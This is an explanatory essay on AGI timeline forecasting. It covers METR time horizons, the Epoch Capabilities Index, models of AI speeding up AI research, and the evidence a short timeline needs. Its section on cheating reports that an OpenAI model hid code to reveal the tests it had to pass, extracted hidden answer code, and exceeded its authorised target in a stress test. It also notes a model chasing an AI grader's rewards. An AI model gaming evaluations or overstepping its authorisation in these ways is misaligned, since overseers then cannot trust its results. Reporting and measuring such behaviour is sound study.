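In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January values for the newer models are somewhat too high.

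How fast horizons have grown depends on where the fitted line starts:

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Yearly growth, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Starting the trend at a later date catches a real change sooner, but it leaves fewer models, so one unusually good result can change the slope. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. Using the larger task set lowered the estimated task length for one version of GPT-4 by 35% and raised it for GPT-5 by 55%, which accounts for much of the fall in the post-2023 doubling time from 165 to 131 days. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, are about four months.

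Models released since September 2026 are harder to place on the chart. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Todd has estimated the best available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, so it assumes horizons have kept pace with the index.

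In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations of public models. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

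Another group tested GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon under this restriction at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a level its authors had expected around the end of the decade. The model had nearly saturated that task set as well.

### Extending the line

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a target length and a success rate:

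waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target length / current horizon)

A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, and a work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7 doublings. The starting point is lower at 80% success, where the Forecasting Research Institute puts Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

| Target | Doublings needed | Wait if doubling takes 89 days | 4 months | 7 months |
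|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month at 50% success | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| Work-year at 50% | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| Work-month at 80% | 5.7 | 17 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| Work-year at 80% | 9.3 | 27 months | 37 months | 65 months |

Counting from March 2026, AI would succeed at half of the tasks that take a person a work-year by late 2027 if task length doubles every 89 days, by summer 2028 if it doubles every four months, and by spring 2030 if it doubles every seven months. The slowest of these trends reaches that target 28 months after the fastest. Changing the target also moves the date. At a four-month doubling time, AI would reach 80% success on work-year tasks about two years after it reaches 50% success on work-month tasks. People who agree about the trend can therefore disagree about the date by nearly as much, because they choose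 different targets.

Measured task length also depends on which people are timed. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. AI agents did about as well as would be expected from the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, Mythos Preview's 16 hours would correspond to between about one and three hours of an insider's time. Extrapolating from that lower figure would add 9 to 17 months to the forecast if task length doubles every four months.

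No formula can determine which target corresponds to AGI. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Estimates of that horizon depend on the shape of the curve. The logistic curve above puts Mythos Preview's 99% horizon at about 5 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. That curve gives about 14 minutes.

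### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster can also combine many tests, so that harder ones take over as easier ones saturate. Epoch AI estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope a for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

matches the published results as closely as possible. Models don't all have to take the same tests. If an old model and a new one both took some tests in common with a third model, Epoch AI can place all three on the same scale.

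The best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that growth since April 2024 had been about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

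The index and the time horizon are fairly consistent with each other. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles for every five ECI points. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. Before April 2024 the index was rising by about eight points a year, which implies a doubling every seven or eight months. So the ECI supports the idea that progress sped up around 2024, though both measures rely mainly on tasks a program can score and could share a bias.

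The ECI gives less support for another speed-up in 2026, at least among public models. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by about 16 points a year, close to the existing trend. Marcus notes that Mythos Preview, which caused alarm when it appeared on METR's chart, wasn't far off the ECI trend either.

Anthropic's version of the index, which also includes unreleased models, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR warned that this index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with the frontier for much of that time.

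### Too few long tasks

METR's January set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, few remain to show where it would start to fail, so METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, which is over a year of progress at four months per doubling. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's own staff have urged people not to treat the latest results as exact.

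The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The true doubling time could also be different if METR's strongest contractors mostly worked on the hardest tasks, a bias that couldn't be ruled out.

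Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have made progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. It doesn't explain the rapid growth in 2025, when horizons rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, doubling about every 16 weeks.

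### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

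An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model solves 40% of its 12-hour attempts honestly, cheats on 30% and fails the other 30%. With the curve used earlier, the evaluator has three possible readings:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate at 12 hours | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | 7.5 hours |
| Left out | 57% | 17 hours |
| Counts as success | 70% | 32 hours |

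Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task without cheating, while leaving those attempts out assumes it would have done about as well on them as on the rest. Counting them as successes measures something closer to the ability to cheat, which may matter for safety but isn't the skill METR set out to test.

It isn't clear whether the problem is getting better. OpenAI reports that, in a test with a very hard or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra tends to chase whatever an AI grader will reward and is bad at working out what the user wanted.

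### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and almost none involve working with anyone else. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. However, performance improved at a similar rate on both halves, so messiness may delay the trend without slowing it.

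Figures from inside AI companies are a more direct test of that. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Drawing a logistic curve through each month's two percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, only slightly slower than on METR's tasks. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes.

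Two points are very few for fitting a curve, especially at 80%, which lies outside the data. But Naam, using more detailed figures, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI (after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools) and 9 minutes for Google. The horizons predicted from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading and that the gap is growing.

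Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, while METR's contractors are new to theirs. METR found that this familiarity made a 5-to-18-fold difference on its own code. Dividing the 33-fold gap by that difference leaves a factor of about two to seven. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they assigned harder tasks, the figures understate progress.

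At 50% success, the results on real research work support a fairly fast trend from a much lower starting point. Going from 2.2 hours in October 2026 to a work-year would take 9.8 doublings, or about four years at five months per doubling. Most employers would want at least 80% success, and at that level these figures grow too little to extrapolate.

### Whether the trend will hold

METR finds that an exponential curve fits its original data much better than a straight line, and that a curve that levels off fits poorly because growth hasn't slowed. The exponential fit is weak evidence about the future, because growth that eventually levels off also looks exponential at first. METR acknowledges that fitting a curve that levels off to early data alone can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

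The evidence about the next year is somewhat better. In its investigation of Anthropic, METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. Infobae reports that METR changed its view of these obstacles several times during the work and had no confidence in the conclusion. AI is also speeding up some of the research, which could keep the trend going even if other inputs grow more slowly.

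*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that growth has been unusually fast since 2024 because companies were quickly expanding reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. If reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 50% of the training budget over two years, while the whole budget triples each year, spending on it grows 450-fold. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. Growth in the ECI hadn't clearly slowed by September 2026.

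Electricity supply also limits computing budgets. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 drew about 946 megawatts. As an illustration, if keeping to the trend took four times as much computing power each year, and chips did 1.4 times as much work per unit of electricity each year, the power needed would grow almost threefold a year. It would reach about 3 gigawatts by late 2027, when the 89-day trend reaches a work-year, and about 41 gigawatts by spring 2030, when the seven-month trend does. Forty-one gigawatts is around a twelfth of average electricity use in the United States.

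Three gigawatts would be hard to build in a year but doesn't seem impossible, especially if developers spread training over several sites. Forty-one gigawatts would require power stations, grid connections and chip factories that take years to build. Shortages of chips and electricity are therefore a bigger problem for someone who extrapolates the slower trend to 2030 than for someone who expects the faster one to finish in 2027. Better algorithms would reduce the computing needed, and the fourfold figure may be wrong in either direction.

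Even if the trend in software continues, AGI might come later because AI lags in other fields. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is 100 times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, that field reaches the same level about two years after software does. If they double every seven months, it takes almost four years.

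## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend line means choosing a growth rate and assuming it holds. A quantitative model instead includes the causes of growth, such as more chips, more researchers or help from AI, and how strongly each one acts. Anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see how far the forecast date moves. In recent models, one of the most important assumptions is how much AI speeds up AI research.

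### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the best-known early model, compared the computation needed to train transformative AI with the most computation anyone could afford. Cotra estimated the requirement from biology, using figures such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, or the computation all animal brains performed during evolution. The requirement falls as algorithms improve, and the affordable amount rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Cotra's median date for the affordable amount to reach the requirement was around 2050, but the model left out the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

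Cotra's least accurate input was the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that algorithms have been getting three times as efficient every year, which halves the computation needed in under eight months.

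For example, suppose that in 2020 transformative AI needed 100 billion times as much computation as the largest training run up to then. Suppose also that spending on training doubles every two years, chip prices halve every two and a half, and better algorithms halve the computation required every two and a half. The largest training run would then meet the requirement after 28 years, in 2048. If algorithms instead tripled in efficiency every year, it would do so after 15 years, in about 2035.

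### Adding the feedback

Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback loop from AI to AI research. As AI takes over more cognitive tasks, it contributes to research on algorithms and chips, which produces better AI, which takes over more tasks. The blogger snewman summarises the result as a median of 2.9 years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 12.5 years, so the model allows for either a sudden or a gradual change.

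Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds more chips. The software loop will probably come first, because training a new model takes much less time than building a factory. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software alone could plausibly produce faster and faster progress, even if the hardware supply stopped growing.

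Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly AI becomes more useful for research compared with how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose a milestone is five years away at today's pace, and divide the work into five steps of a year each. If each step makes research 25% faster, the steps take 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months. If each step also makes the next one 15% harder, some of that gain disappears.

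| Research gets faster, per step | Problems get harder, per step | Total wait | Date, counting from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60 months | January 2032 |
| 25% | 0% | 40 months | May 2030 |
| 0% | 15% | 81 months | October 2033 |
| 25% | 15% | 51 months | April 2031 |
| 10% | 15% | 66 months | July 2032 |

In the last row AI really does speed up research, but the milestone still arrives later than it would at today's pace.

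### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model follows a leading AI company through several milestones. The first is the automated coder, which the project defines as an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones include a superhuman AI researcher, then an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is how the project defines AGI, and finally superintelligence.

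The feedback works like this:

1. AI agents and human engineers together supply coding work, which lets the company run experiments faster.
2. Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and interpreting them, determines how much the company learns from each one.
3. The experiments, which also need computing power, lead to better algorithms.
4. Better algorithms and more training computation produce a more capable AI.
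5. That AI does more of the coding and has better research taste, so the next round goes faster.

Better algorithms get harder to find as research advances, which slows the cycle. Staff and computing power also grow more slowly in later years, and the AI Futures Project gives this as one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

The first version, in December 2025, used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be. In April 2026 the team switched to METR's newer data and made other changes. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

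In August the team added two more ways to locate the automated coder, revenue and coding uplift, and gave the most weight to uplift. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the project extrapolates the part above 1:

months until automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an automated coder would give, and d is the number of months it takes for the part above 1 to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter:

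| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
| An automated coder gives an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

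Nobody knows exactly what uplift an automated coder would give, but the forecast date hardly depends on it. This is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, where people disagree by many doublings about the right target. But today's uplift is hard to measure. The estimate of 1.04 comes from a METR study that probably underestimated uplift, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The estimate of 4 comes from people judging their own productivity.

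The August update also slowed the model's later stages by allowing for the time it takes to train a new AI after finding a better algorithm. The forecasts now consistently assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or voluntary slowdown. Previously, some team members had made this assumption while the documentation implied the opposite. A reader who accepts a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by some date, but thinks there is a 30% chance that a slowdown pushes it past that date, would lower the forecast to 35%.

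The forecasters adjust the model's results using their own judgment. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% because 70% felt too confident. The team's sharp revision in November suggests that allowing more for errors in the model itself would have been justified.

### titotal's critique

Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers stress-test influential models of this kind, as they do in climate science. In June 2025 titotal, the forum user who helped correct the Forecasting Research Institute's report, published one of the most thorough tests so far, a critique of the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, which had its own forecast of coding ability.

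The main target was an assumption that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. In one important version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the time for n doublings is

d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

which never exceeds 10d, however large n is. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, ten doublings take 29 months and twenty take 40. At a steady 4.5 months they would take 45 and 90. After 45 months the accelerating horizon is infinite, whether it started at one hour or one second. titotal objected that this made the date nearly independent of what AI could do today, and that the curve fitted past data poorly.

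Lifland accepted several corrections and changed the model. In July 2025, his median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because METR had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. But he kept the faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling.

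That reply shows why growth has to speed up eventually, but not when the speedup starts or how large it is. The December 2025 model's forecast still depended heavily on both. When one user of the online version made every doubling equally hard, the forecast date for the automated coder moved to 2042, about a decade later than with Lifland's settings. Using uplift makes the forecast less sensitive to this assumption, though the team still expects uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially.

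titotal was criticising the reasoning, not arguing for a particular date. If an automated coder arrives in 2027, the original model will still have been a poor reason to expect it.

### Share of the work and speed gained

Measurements of research uplift are easy to misread because the share of work that AI does is different from the time it saves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so part of the rise could come from changes in how they rate. Also in September, the company reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration.

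Those two findings fit together. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that work gets.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI does it 4 times as fast | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
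|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 20 |

Even if AI did 80% of the work instantly, people would still need a fifth of the original time for the rest, so research could go at most five times as fast. Anthropic's speedup could exceed 1.35, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. The table also shows why a long period of modest gains could end abruptly, since the limit rises from 5 to 20 when AI's share of the work goes from 80% to 95%.

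Faster thinking doesn't directly shorten the time experiments take. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs. If researchers spent half their time waiting for results, instant coding and analysis would at most double their speed. However, AI could choose better experiments, and past algorithmic improvements have reduced the computing power that experiments need.

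OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have built an "automated research intern" is also about the work AI does. The company defines the intern as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet more than half of its agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene. Such a system could save researchers a lot of time or very little, depending on how long they spend supervising it.

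### How much faster Anthropic got

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the fullest evidence about speed and is the source of the twofold estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

| What the figure describes | Factor | Basis |
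|---|---|---|
| Own productivity, technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | Self-reports to METR |
| Own productivity, Anthropic staff with Mythos Preview | About 4 | Self-reports |
| Own productivity, Anthropic staff with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 | Informal Slack polls |
| Anthropic's rate of progress, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Benchmark index |
| Anthropic's rate of progress, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 | Benchmark index |
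| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 | Benchmark index |

According to Infobae, METR calls the Slack polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's gain. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

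Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR also thinks that other factors probably mattered more than AI help in late 2025. But it is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it by October 2026. Sceptics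 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author also works at OpenAI. METR's claim and the sceptics' could both be true, since a company can spend extra computing on experiments and AI agents as well as on training.

If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Its effect on research must have been larger, because much of the progress comes from bigger training runs. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms had been improving threefold a year and training computation had been growing four- to fivefold, so algorithms supplied about 40% of the combined growth. If all of AI's contribution came through algorithms, algorithms would have to improve about 2.7 times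 as fast as before. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up on 70% of the research work and none on the rest would produce that. The staff may have exaggerated, but their figure of 12 is compatible with METR's figure of 2.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of that report was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Outside forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows AI automation closely, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

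### When the feedback sustains itself

A twofold acceleration doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if staff, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their rough calculation has three parts:

1. Making algorithms ten times as efficient adds about 15 points to the ECI.
2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year. Keeping up the pace through another tenfold gain in efficiency therefore takes about ten times the effort.
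3. The loop sustains itself only if an AI 15 points better multiplies research effort by ten, or about 15% per point with continuous compounding.

They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. This assumes that AI gave engineers no uplift in February 2025 and fourfold uplift 16 points later, which they think is very likely too generous. At that rate, a 15-point gain multiplies research effort by only 3.7, which makes the feedback about 56% as strong as it needs to be.

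Feedback of that strength couldn't sustain itself, but it could still more than double the pace of algorithmic progress as long as companies keep adding staff and chips. Each proportional gain in algorithms leads to another 56% as large, which leads to a third 56% as large as the second, and so on, until the gains total 2.3 times the original.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same threshold with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. In the paper's model, a company can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and it can also progress rapidly without crossing it. The pace of progress alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a company has crossed the threshold.

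Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be about 1.8 times stronger. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, Naam's range corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points, instead of 4. METR's survey of technical workers gives an uplift of 1.4 to 2, which overlaps with that range. Much of the gap between the two estimates could therefore depend on how much more productive AI makes researchers, which companies could measure with controlled experiments.

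Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report weakens that argument, at least for Anthropic, but his point about diminishing returns holds up better. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to extraordinary within a few years by persistently trying many ideas.

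Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon, because the gain per ECI point appears to be rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call their calibration "very loose" and say the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead quickly to AGI, as Tadepalli argued. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate at first on tasks where a program can check the result. The acceleration could also come in spurts. If the code that runs AI chips already reaches half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and progress then depends on problems where AI may help less. Skills that are hard to check may need data that better algorithms can't replace. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and Lifland guessed in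 August that modelling data separately would make the model's forecast dates a bit later.

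## The evidence a short timeline needs

A lack of data on skills that are hard to check could delay AGI for years after AI takes over most coding. A short timeline gives at least even odds to AGI within about five years, so anyone who holds one must expect developers to solve this problem, and several others, in time. The case rests on five claims about those years:

1. Continued improvement: current methods, or close relatives of them, keep producing more capable systems.
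2. Transfer: gains on tasks that a program can check carry over to open-ended work.
3. Reliability: systems finish long tasks without a person having to rescue them.
4. Learning on the job: systems get better at a particular job by doing it, as new employees do.
5. Sustained pace: money, chips and electricity keep growing fast enough, or AI speeds up research enough to make up the difference.

### Multiplying the five claims

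If a forecaster gives each of the five claims a 60% chance and the claims are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But one advance in training could improve transfer, reliability and learning together, and a stall would probably hurt all three, so the combined chance is probably higher than 8%.

A simple way to include this is to imagine two possible worlds, again with invented numbers. The forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the current approach to AI is basically sound, in which case each claim has a 90% chance. Otherwise each claim has a 40% chance. Each claim still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now

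0.4 × 0.9⁵ + 0.6 × 0.4⁵ = 24%

which is three times the figure for independent claims. Evidence for one claim also raises the others:

| Claims already known to hold | Chance that the next one holds | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| One | 70% | 40% |
| Two | 79% | 58% |
| Three | 84% | 73% |
| Four | 87% | 87% |

This forecaster starts well short of a short timeline but would adopt one as soon as evidence settled any two claims.

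Longer lists of claims make the mistake worse. Ten independent claims at 60% each would give a joint probability of 0.6%. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. That is the right method, but it is hard to assume nine steps have succeeded and judge the tenth without falling back on today's doubts. The product also covers only one route to AGI. Allowing a 5% chance that AGI arrives some other way if the chain fails raises a 24% estimate to 28%.

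### Whether current methods keep improving

Sarma and colleagues say the most informative evidence on continued improvement will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. In early 2026 the largest runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion. People on both sides expect test scores to keep rising at the larger scale. Good results on problems unlike the training data, especially long problems about cause and effect, would support the claim that improvement will continue, while a plateau in those results despite the extra spending would count against it. Between 2026 and 2032, developers may also use up the high-quality public text written by people, and nobody knows how well artificial data can replace it.

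LeCun objects that language models lack an internal model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. He proposes a system that learns abstract patterns from observation instead of predicting the next word. The best reply is that office work may not require an infant's understanding of objects, and that a system can hardly finish a 12-hour software task without some planning. But that evidence comes from code, so we can infer little from it about work that depends on physical things. LeCun's own dates are also earlier than his criticism suggests. In 2024 he said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

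Marcus argued in a 2022 essay that deep learning was hitting a wall, partly because neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 41 points since then. Marcus can reply that some of the gains came from letting models run code and check proofs with formal software, the kind of symbolic tools he wanted to add. Even if so, this doesn't support a late date, because developers have already combined these tools with neural networks. His point about unreliability in unfamiliar situations is more serious.

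A forum essay from April 2025 made a similar point, predicting that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent at the start of 2030. Every model tested at the time scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve. The essay also cited everyday mistakes, such as a model naming a 2025 event as the cause of a 2024 one. Commenters reasonably replied that the designers choose the puzzles because current models fail them, so low scores soon after release are unsurprising.

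### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these puzzle tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The foundation reported best AI scores of 0.5% around the time of release (Claude Opus 4.6), 30.2% in July (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% in September (GPT-6 Astra).

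On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and manages the model's memory. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so its score is better for comparing models. But a customer would get the memory features too, so the higher score may be a better measure of what the product can do.

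The foundation says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. It designs its tests around abilities that ordinary people have and AI lacks, so a high score shows that one known gap has closed, but others may remain. François Chollet, who created the tests, has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. Still, this test used unfamiliar problems, and the best score rose by 62 points in about six months. Anyone who cited the low scores of 2025 as evidence for a late date should count the rise as evidence for an earlier one.

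Other parts of the forum essay have held up better. Large effects on productivity still haven't appeared, but the forecasts in the surveys it relied on have since moved to much earlier dates.

### Two research papers written by agents

AI has improved very quickly at research tasks whose results can be checked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that systems went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success on work without known answers would be evidence that this progress carries over to such work, and a growing gap between the two kinds of work would be evidence against it.

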